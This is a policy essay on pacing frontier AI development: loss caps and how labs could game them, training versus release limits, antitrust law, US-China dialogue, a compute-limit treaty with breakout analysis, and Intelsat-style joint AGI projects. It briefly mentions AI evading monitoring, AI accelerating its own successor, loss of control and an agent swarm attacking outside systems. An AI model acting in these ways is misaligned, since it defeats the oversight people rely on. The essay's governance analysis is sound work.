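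This answer is convincing only if the labs extend the limit beyond pretraining. Otherwise, Kaplan's third objection would apply in full, and the labs would have moved the race to the stage he considers harder to control. Evidence from 2024 may also exaggerate the problem. Reinforcement learning was new then and offered easy gains, while much of OpenAI's progress in 2026 has come from pretraining, so a cap on loss would slow OpenAI more now than it would have two years ago.

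According to oaoage, Kaplan's alternative is to track a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are more closely related to the danger that worries both companies, but they are harder to quantify in a way that rivals would trust.

### Can labs cheat on perplexity?

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of cheating, in which a lab trains an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test a probability of zero, and one such miss makes perplexity infinite. The model would therefore score as very weak and fall well within any limit. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a lab might find subtler ones, so auditors would need to read the training code and data. They could also give the model a little extra training to see whether its loss suddenly improved.

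Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating. Labs cut text into fragments in different ways, and longer fragments are harder to predict. A model with a loss of 0.9 on fragments averaging three characters predicts text as well as one with a loss of 1.2 on fragments averaging four, since both have a loss of 0.3 per character. If a lab switched to longer fragments for sound technical reasons, its models would seem to get worse.

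Each lab also currently tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs' losses are falling but not which lab is ahead. Larsen and colleagues think this is easy to fix, because a third party could write one test for all the labs. The test would have to stay secret, since a lab that trained on it would appear to reach the limit before it really had, and a rival might learn from it what to leave out of its training.

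The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could do much of this work, and would also provide the outside tracking that Fudenberg and Koh recommend for keeping a joint slowdown stable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not name anyone to check the labs.

### Limits on training and limits on release

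In June 2026 the government restricted who could use finished models. A ceiling on release also applies to finished models, so a lab may train any model but may not sell one above the limit. Pachocki's ceiling would apply earlier, to the pretrained model from which a lab makes its products.

A release limit and a training limit look identical to someone comparing products on sale, since in the example the follower draws level with the leader in month four either way. But under a release limit, the leader finishes the period with a completed model that is six months better, which it can release on the day the limit lifts. If training was limited instead, the leader has only untried methods and would need months to turn them into a model.

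A lab can also use an unreleased model for its own research. Suppose this makes each lab work 25% faster once it has passed the public limit. The leader then makes 7.5 months of progress in the six months before the limit lifts. The follower passes the limit four months after the leader, so it makes 2.5 months of progress beyond the limit in the remaining two. When the limit lifts, the gap is five months, up from four. A release limit can therefore widen the gap between the labs' best models even as the gap between their public models disappears. It also prevents followers from distilling the leader's unreleased model, which spies could still steal.

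The great advantage of release limits is that everyone can see whether a lab has kept to them. They make sense against misuse by customers, but do very little about the danger of AI helping to build its successor, because that happens before release. A training limit suits that danger better, but someone has to be inside the lab to enforce it.

### Do limits protect the leaders?

In September, Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objected to who was proposing the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf did not think such a company should set the pace for everyone, or that the industry should regulate itself.

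A joint slowdown can be profitable whether or not AI is dangerous. In the earlier example, a $10 billion training run brings in $12 billion, but only $4 billion of that is new money for the industry. The other $8 billion comes from the other lab's customers. If the two labs agreed to skip the run, they would be $6 billion better off between them, and customers would go without the better model.

A ceiling is nevertheless an odd way for a leader to protect itself, because it helps the leading labs as a group more than the lab in first place. In the example, the follower catches up at full speed while the leader is held at the limit, and for two months the leader has no better product to sell. While the limit holds, no newcomer can win customers by overtaking the leading group, as Anthropic did in 2024. Auditors, internal control teams and embedded evaluators also cost a small lab a larger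 share of its income than they cost Google.

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. In his November essay he writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. I give more weight to support from people who don't profit from a slowdown, such as Larsen and colleagues. The suspicion of regulatory capture is strongest when the labs choose what is measured, because that choice affects who wins. A cap on loss restricts least the lab that gets most out of reinforcement learning, and a cap on overall capability would remove that advantage. An outside body that chose the measure and set the level would answer most of Karpf's complaint.

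### The antitrust problem

American AI labs that agree to slow development may be violating antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) identifies four antitrust risks for labs that cooperate on safety: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. An agreed pause most resembles restricting output, since the labs would jointly hold back a better product.

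Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Justice Department has also sued over an alleged agreement to slow a technology. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing.

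A president's signature does not make an agreement on shared limits legal. When oil companies argued in 1940 that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The labs could probably carry out the audits in the White House accord without much legal risk, because each company audits only itself. Their regular meetings would become riskier if the labs began to discuss how fast to train.

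Each lab can safely decide by itself to stop at a certain loss, and Kaplan reads Pachocki's proposal as limits that labs would adopt individually. But a lab that stops alone risks losing customers, as OpenAI says it did in September. The promise "we will stop if you do" makes a slowdown bearable, but it is also what looks most like an illegal agreement. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

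Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of lawsuits can discourage useful cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what the law allows. He proposes guidance from the competition authorities and new laws modelled on existing ones for joint research and information-sharing. Three existing American arrangements show how much protection such measures could give:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets courts weigh the benefits of a registered joint venture against its harms, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It suits labs that test models together much better than labs that agree not to train them.
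- The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan. Private companies and customers can still sue.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

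The last option is the closest fit for a shared limit, though it would help labs cooperate under the same law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Any exemption should cover only the limit itself and leave prices, customers and products below the limit to competition. The labs could avoid sharing sensitive figures with each other by reporting their results to an evaluator, who would announce only whether each lab had stayed within the limit.

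Congress could also impose the limits directly. Amodei's second essay outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Labs would not need an exemption to obey a statute, because they would not be making an agreement with one another. A statute would also apply to American labs that never signed the accord, but a Chinese lab four months behind could reach the same limit four months later and keep going.

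## Agreements between the United States and China

A law that slowed only American labs would let Chinese labs catch up, so limits on all frontier labs need the agreement of both governments. In 2026 the two governments resumed official talks about AI, which they had first held in Geneva in 2024. No known agreement between them restricts what a lab may build.

### A dialogue, an incident channel and a promise about war

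At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The American side brought a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

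China's leader, Xi Jinping, then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese state news agency's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it artificial intelligence throughout. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

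Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the negotiations, described a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to cover human oversight and ways to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

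The clearest result of the November exchange came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding first as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and then as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". The difference matters because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision without starting a major operation. The wider version would come close to the restriction on autonomous warfare that the Pentagon had tried to make Anthropic drop.

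Even the narrower version goes beyond the countries' previous agreement. At a 2024 meeting in Lima, they said that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, a declaration China had long resisted, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work.

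Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. That decision probably affects the gap between American and Chinese labs more than everything the two leaders agreed in 2026.

### Trump's refusal to share a lead

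Trump has ruled out closer cooperation with China. As Xi's visit ended, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On the morning of 29 September, hours before he signed the voluntary accord with American company leaders, he rejected working with Xi on governing AI, saying this would make it harder for American companies to outdo Chinese ones (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

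China is more open to rules. Its foreign ministry welcomed further talks with Washington but insisted on the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's attitude. A country that is behind can favour rules both because it fears the technology and because it wants to slow the country ahead, and Xi's statements do not show how much weight he gives to each reason.

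### What different agreements would do to the labs

An incident channel does not directly change competition among labs, because it carries warnings only after something has gone wrong and neither government has promised to restrict a lab in response. It could still affect competition indirectly, for instance if a warning alarmed the US government into withdrawing a model, as the Amazon report did in June.

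The channel needs a definition of an incident. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by a Geneva security-policy centre, proposes that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours. Its list of such incidents includes autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, significant loss of control and the theft of a model's weights. The swarm of agents that attacked outside computer systems this year would belong on the list if its attack did harm. Theft would be more awkward to report through the channel, because the victim's government would often suspect the other government.

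Shared testing would give each country information about the other's AI. Former American officials quoted by the South China Morning Post see this as a benefit of safety talks, since the United States could learn about China's advances and weaknesses. China could learn the same about American labs, and in some race models a laggard that discovers it is close behind cuts corners. China would also learn more from a joint test than the United States would, because anyone can download and test most of the best Chinese models once they are released, while the leading American ones are closed. The two governments could reduce this problem by writing the tests together, testing their own labs and sharing only whether a model passed, but each would then have to trust the other's examiners.

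Only limits that each side can verify would directly change the pace. Joint development would also change the number of projects, but Trump's remarks rule it out for now.

### A treaty to stop the race

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, have drafted the strictest detailed version of such limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using today's safe AI applications.

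The draft sets its limits in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must move it to a declared site where inspectors can watch its use.

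The upper limit of 10^24 operations is very low by current standards, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 66 times as high. The limit on clusters follows from the limit on training. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its maximum with 16-bit numbers, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. A small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the upper limit only if its owner ran it undisturbed for years.

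Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, because a state could otherwise make chips secretly instead of diverting them from a declared site. The draft bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. Enforcement starts with measures such as sanctions and can escalate to sabotage or military attack on a data centre, even in a country that never joined. A lab could otherwise escape the treaty by moving abroad, but attacking sites in non-member countries might lead the coalition to start a war over a building whose purpose it had misread.

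Under the treaty, American and Chinese labs could still compete on price and service. They would no longer compete to build the most capable model unless they found a way to do so with 10^24 operations.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

They probably would find one in time if research continued. With the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now fits under a limit of 10^24 after *t* years, where

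6^*t* = 10^26 / 10^24 = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6.

Training a model as capable as GPT-5 would become legal slightly sooner, after 2.3 years. A limit that weakens over time in this way also helps the follower, because both countries could legally train such a model at about the same time, and by then the leader would have lost the advantage it gained from training a larger one.

The last column of the table shows the limit that would be needed after three years to rule out the same capabilities that a limit of 10^24 operations rules out today. That future limit depends heavily on the rate of improvement.

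| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^24 operations do the work of 10^26 | Equivalent limit after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 3 × 10^23 |
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10^21 |

The first two rows apply if the research ban works fairly well. A halt would itself slow algorithmic progress, because labs could no longer test new methods in large runs. Some of the sixfold gain may exist only in such runs. If so, the limit would lose its effect more slowly than the last row implies.

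Compute thresholds are already becoming less effective. The GCSP article finds that a South Korean law, a Chinese standards framework and a draft American bill all set the threshold for the most advanced systems at about 10^26 operations. It suggests a band of 10^26 to 10^27 as an international reference point for extra scrutiny, combined with a test of whether a model's abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. Yet by Kaplan's figures, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that band. They would be exempt from the extra scrutiny if a model had to meet both tests, whereas a rule that required only one would cover any with sufficiently advanced abilities.

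The article recommends reviewing the band as algorithms improve, and the MIRI draft also provides for revising its thresholds. Regular revision can offset algorithmic progress that is public. Examiners could retrain a standard model each year with the best published methods, measure how many operations it needs, and lower the limit in proportion. Because training could become up to six times more efficient between annual reviews, the limit would have to start at a sixth of the level the treaty aimed to enforce.

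Revision fails when progress is secret, and a state that discovers a method ten times as efficient gains from keeping it secret while the examiners would go on measuring the old one. Revision also cannot undo training that has already happened. People can keep improving an existing model by giving it better tools or more time on each answer, neither of which counts as training.

Limits that keep falling eventually become impossible to enforce. If the threshold for a declared cluster fell sixfold a year along with the others, it would drop from 16 chips to fewer than three after one year and to less than half a chip after two. Inspectors can keep track of thousands of data centres, but probably not of every powerful gaming computer. Lowering the limits may therefore work for a few years, but after that the treaty depends on the research ban.

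### Verification and breakout

Arms-control experts use "breakout" for the time a state would need to build a weapon after deciding to break its commitments. For AI, breakout is the time a cheating state would need to regain the lead. A treaty is fairly safe if inspectors can detect cheating and other states can respond within that time.

The number of chips mostly determines how long the training itself would take. The figures in the table are based on the same 5 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second. In the second case, the cheating state has also spent a year secretly improving its algorithms at the usual sixfold rate.

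| Computing power used | Time to train a 10^26 model | After a year of secret research |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 6.3 years | 13 months |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 7.6 months | 39 days |
| Huawei's Horinger site (81,000) | 29 days | 5 days |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 (1.1 million) | 2 days | 8 hours |

The table's times for the big sites are too short, because no lab can use a million chips with perfect efficiency, and later training and failed experiments add months, but comparing the rows is still useful. Someone hiding a thousand chips has little chance of regaining the lead soon without a secret advance in algorithms. Ten thousand hidden chips are a real threat, and they might draw only about 14 megawatts, little enough to hide in an industrial building.

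Satellite images alone can't show how many chips a site holds precisely enough to verify an agreement. The upper end of Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate for Horinger is 60,000 chips above the central figure, and a state could train a 10^26 model on that many in less than six weeks. Inspectors would need to count the chips inside the building and compare the total with factory records.

It is harder to tell what declared chips are being used for. The MIRI draft lets existing models keep serving customers, which takes many chips. Reinforcement learning looks similar from outside, because the model spends much of its time producing answers. Inspectors could look for ordinary pretraining by measuring the data passing between groups of chips, since pretraining needs a constant, heavy exchange. This would work less well for reinforcement learning, which can be spread across groups that communicate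 less.

A state could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and taking over an existing site. Other countries would know immediately, but the table shows how little time they would have to react. The main deterrent would be their ability to restart too, which would limit the cheating state's lead to days or weeks. This would deter the United States less than China as long as the United States has far more chips, because it would expect to win if both restarted on the same day. China would therefore have good reason to ask for the largest clusters to be dismantled first. The United States would then be giving up its biggest advantage, which it could recover only by rebuilding them.

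### Why the leader and the follower want different freezes

A cap on AI capabilities lets the follower catch up once the leader reaches it, while a freeze at current levels preserves the leader's advantage. This difference can block an agreement between the United States and China even if both governments fear disaster.

Each state values a future without disaster at 100 and a disaster at 0. Having the better AI adds 20 to a state's result, and having the worse one subtracts 20. If the states continue to race, the leader has an 80% chance of staying ahead and the chance of disaster is 10%. The leader's expected result from racing is therefore 0.9 × (100 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20), or 100.8. Either type of agreement reduces the chance of disaster to 2%.

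| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 100.8 | 79.2 |
| Freeze at present positions | 117.6 | 78.4 |
| Common ceiling, ending level | 98 | 98 |

The leader rejects the common ceiling because it would rather risk disaster than lose its advantage. The follower narrowly rejects the freeze because racing offers a chance to overtake. But both would do better than by racing under a compromise that let the leader keep half its advantage, with payoffs of 107.8 for the leader and 88.2 for the follower.

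Such a compromise is hard to specify in an agreement. Negotiators would need to agree on how large the advantage is, and each country has unreleased models that the other has not seen. They could try to compensate the leading country in other ways, such as with trade concessions, in return for a common ceiling.

The result also depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. In this example, the leader accepts a common ceiling if it thinks the chance of disaster from racing is above 12.5%. Trump has called such fears a hoax. If racing carried no extra danger, one side's gain from an agreement would equal the other's loss, and it would make sense for the leader to refuse to share its lead.

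The MIRI treaty starts as the freeze in the second row, because each country keeps the models it already has, and moves towards the common ceiling as the threshold becomes less effective. China would therefore find the treaty more attractive the weaker the treaty's research ban turned out to be.

### Can the two governments agree on limits?

Chatham House, a British think tank, considers a binding agreement politically impossible at present. In its view, the United States has no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. International institutions have little power to enforce rules, and governments lack the staff and computing power to check what companies tell them. Britain's AI safety institute began with £100 million over two years, which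 Chatham House says is less than big private labs spend in a week. Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination.

The United States has more incentive to reach an agreement with China than it first appears. Domestic regulation does not restrain Chinese labs, and Trump's allies object to it on those grounds. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned in September that with heavy regulation "we'll lose the race to China". An agreement that bound both countries would address that objection. American voters might also support one, since 55% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month said slowing AI development would be good.

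Technical measures could partly address China's objection to inspections. Inspectors could count chips, track them from the factory and measure their electricity use without learning anything about a model's weights. But they would still have to distinguish training from serving, and the more accurately they did so, the more they would learn about a lab's methods. Chatham House is probably right that Beijing would refuse that today, and American labs would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors too.

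The GCSP article argues that states rarely start with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they began with narrow, practical measures and built on them. The major powers already worry about the same risks from AI, such as cyberattacks and help in making biological weapons, so they could begin with shared tests and incident reports. In September, the United States and China set up a channel in the middle of a contest over chips, which fits this account. The history is less encouraging about limits on the pace of AI development, because a halt to frontier training would stop the advances both countries are competing for, whereas aircraft safety rules don't require the leading manufacturer to stop improving its planes.

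Chatham House's prediction about a crisis and the GCSP article's case for small steps can both be right. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. A serious incident could quickly convince both leaders that racing is more dangerous than they had thought, which in the example above is enough to make a common ceiling acceptable. But they would still lack records of where the chips are and inspectors who know how to check them. Developing both takes years, so officials would have to start while their leaders still rejected the limits that the records and inspectors were meant to enforce.

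## A joint international project on the model of Intelsat

President Trump has refused to share an American lead with China, but a joint project to build advanced AI could start without China. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, describes one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The United States and eight allies would develop AGI together and restrict the models that private labs in their countries could train. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

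### Members, shares and votes

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make China more likely to join.

| Shareholder | Share | Terms |
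|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion and votes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion and vote |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Half split equally between countries, half by population |
| Later buyers | 23% | Sold in stages; countries vote, companies and individuals do not |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). They include which lab to hire, what values to train into the AI, and when to deploy a model or release its weights.

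How far this restrains Washington depends on how votes are counted. If the rule requires two-thirds of all shares, the United States needs another 14.7 points, which is nearly everything the other founders hold. But if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and could pass the two-thirds mark alone. The only remaining check would be the founders' consent, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out.

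The proposal also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and every founder would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards might do more than a vote to restrain a government that had just gained AGI.

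### What private labs could still do

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models. If effective compute grew 24-fold a year, as assumed for a merger, runs of that size would produce a given capability about four to nine months earlier.

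Outside the project, nobody in a member country could use more than 10^27 operations to train a model without approval. Inspectors would also check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, chiefly AI research, because AI that is good at forecasting or ethical reasoning could help people manage the risks. The note leaves open whether this is technically feasible. Such a narrow restriction looks difficult because a model that writes excellent software already has much of what an AI researcher needs.

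The threshold is more than ten times the compute used to train most of this year's Claude models. If Anthropic quadrupled the compute for such runs every year, it would reach the threshold in about 20 months. Private labs would then depend on better algorithms, which improve about sixfold a year, while the project could also keep adding chips. In 12 months a private lab would make the progress that the project made in just under seven, so it would fall about five months further behind each year. The project could make labs reach the threshold sooner by lowering it.

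Competition between labs would therefore depend largely on which of them the project hired. If it hired only Anthropic, OpenAI could still sell models but would eventually fall behind the frontier. If it hired several labs, they would work on models that none of them owned, and their capabilities would differ little.

### MacAskill's reasons and doubts

MacAskill's main argument for a coalition over a purely American project is that it makes dictatorship less likely. Each country would fear domination by the others and demand checks on the project's power. A coalition would also be more legitimate, and might gain a larger lead by pooling resources. Compared with regulated private labs, a coalition would face less pressure to race, and governments could do more to help it keep spies out. A project with no close competitor could pause for a few months at a time if AI began to improve itself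 very quickly.

A coalition would also be more bureaucratic than a single government. It could fall behind its competitors or make incompetent decisions about a dangerous system, and each additional country would create another opportunity for espionage. It would concentrate power more than private development would, and probably reduce innovation. MacAskill considers a United Nations project more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would be less feasible and could be deadlocked in the Security Council. He tentatively prefers the coalition to all the alternatives, though he is least sure that it is better than well-regulated private development. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress and doesn't plan to continue it.

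The safety argument depends on the project having a real lead, because a hostile Chinese rival close behind could still push it to cut corners on safety. MacAskill proposes giving outsiders a share of the benefits to reduce that hostility, but China would have to accept the terms.

### Intelsat's rise and decline

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the system alone. But the US government wanted a Cold War success that would win over developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

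In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed the interim agreements that set up Intelsat. The organisation launched its first satellite the following April, and its network covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Each country's votes depended on its use of the system, initially estimated from telephone traffic, and the United States started with 60.1% of them. The agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. The share kept falling. *The New Cable-TV Act*, a column from the mid-1980s, puts it at 24%, and *Competition Issues in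 International Satellite Communications*, a 1996 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts it at 19%.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), included a rule to protect Intelsat from rivals. Before a member or a company in its territory set up or used another international system, the member had to consult Intelsat to avoid "significant economic harm" to the network. Intelsat's assembly had six months to respond but could only make recommendations. The treaty exempted satellites used solely for national security, and any member could leave on three months' notice.

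Governments protected Intelsat from competition more than the treaty did. According to GAO, 71% of the national bodies that invested in Intelsat also decided which satellite companies could enter their markets. From 1971 to 1988, American regulators made AT&T divide its transatlantic traffic roughly equally between cables and satellites.

Several private companies applied in 1983 to compete with Intelsat, and in November 1984 President Reagan decided that rival systems were in the national interest. To protect Intelsat, regulators at first barred the newcomers from carrying ordinary telephone calls, so the newcomers sold television links and private business networks. *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005) reports that in 1988 PanAmSat became the first company to start launching satellites for a private global system.

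Fibre-optic cables competed with Intelsat for telephone calls, and they avoid the delays and echoes of satellite calls. They reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. Some of Intelsat's investors came to think that its intergovernmental decision-making was too slow for this market. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private company. It did so in July 2001, and four private investors bought it in January 2005.

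### How long would a joint monopoly last?

Intelsat's competitor PanAmSat launched its first satellite 23 years after Intelsat did. Domestic and regional systems had begun to compete earlier, so Forethought claims only that Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. A joint AI project might not keep a near-monopoly for as long, because better algorithms would let others train increasingly capable models while staying under a threshold set in computing operations.

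MacAskill's project would have much stronger legal protection than Intelsat had, since its members would ban unapproved training instead of just consulting one another. Its monopoly would last as long as they enforced the ban, though a method that produces very capable AI without a training run above the threshold might weaken it, as fibre-optic cable weakened Intelsat's.

The history of Intelsat suggests that the United States would be the member most likely to allow competition with the project. By 1984 COMSAT's share of Intelsat had fallen to about a quarter, so most of the profit from protecting Intelsat went to other countries, while American companies would benefit directly from competition. The fixed 52% share that MacAskill proposes for the United States would weaken that motive. But an American lab that the project had not hired would still lobby for permission to train freely, much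 as American satellite companies lobbied to compete with Intelsat.

His draft also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, requiring members to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The United States could accept such a promise in 1964 because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. A government that expected AGI to make its lead permanent would have less reason to make the promise or keep it.

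### Two other designs, and the comparison with CERN

Many people call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. CERN's founders pooled their money because accelerators had become too expensive, first for universities and then for small countries. They built successively larger machines one at a time, so they could decide at each stage whether to continue. Frontier AI also has enormous fixed costs, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers CERN a poor model because its research has little military use. CERN also had no private companies to displace.

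Belfield prefers the example of the F-35 fighter jet programme. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies get access and contracts according to what they pay. The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. In Belfield's proposed AI partnership, the US government would consult allies and companies but make the decisions itself. The partnership would start with one pilot model and grow if the pilot succeeded.

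The partnership would absorb the remaining labs by controlling the supply of chips. Manufacturers would sell it the newest chips first, and eventually perhaps sell them only to it, and it would pass them on when the next generation arrived. Labs that stayed outside would have to train on older hardware. Belfield expects the number of frontier projects to fall "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If security allowed, licensed companies or public agencies in each member country would receive the finished model, adapt it and sell access.

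He ranks his partnership above both private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second on security and last on feasibility.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led plan, proposes a project without the United States or China. Mid-sized economies would pool chips, researchers and data to train frontier models, and their companies would turn those models into products. Each country's rights would be linked to its contributions, an idea taken from CERN. As a competitor, though, the project would be more like Airbus, through which European countries together challenged Boeing.

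| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| American role | Majority of votes | Makes the decisions | None |
| Effect on frontier rivals | Labs without a contract gradually fall behind | About four become one | Adds one |
| Common base model | Only if the project licenses its models to companies | Yes, for licensed bodies in member countries | Yes, for members' companies |

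Belfield's common base model would replace the models that American labs now train for themselves, leaving the labs to compete on later training, price and service. The Oxford plan's base model would instead mainly help companies that have no frontier model of their own, so it could create competitors for OpenAI and Anthropic while letting both keep their own models.

### Why labs and governments might join

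Leading labs would give up ownership of their best models. In return, under MacAskill's proposal, they would get larger training runs and government help with chips, land and electricity. That offer was more attractive before private money for AI became so plentiful. The control over chips that Belfield proposes would put more pressure on the labs, but he also wants them to join willingly and make a profit, partly to avoid long lawsuits.

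At a private lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced no binding commitments. The leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (iTnews, 2026). Neither idea would require a lab to give up a model.

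MacAskill lists benefits for the United States such as shared costs, foreign researchers and first claim on the best chips. The saving from sharing costs would be modest. He estimates that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the shareholders paid for it in proportion to their stakes, the United States would contribute $520 billion and the eight other founders together $150 billion.

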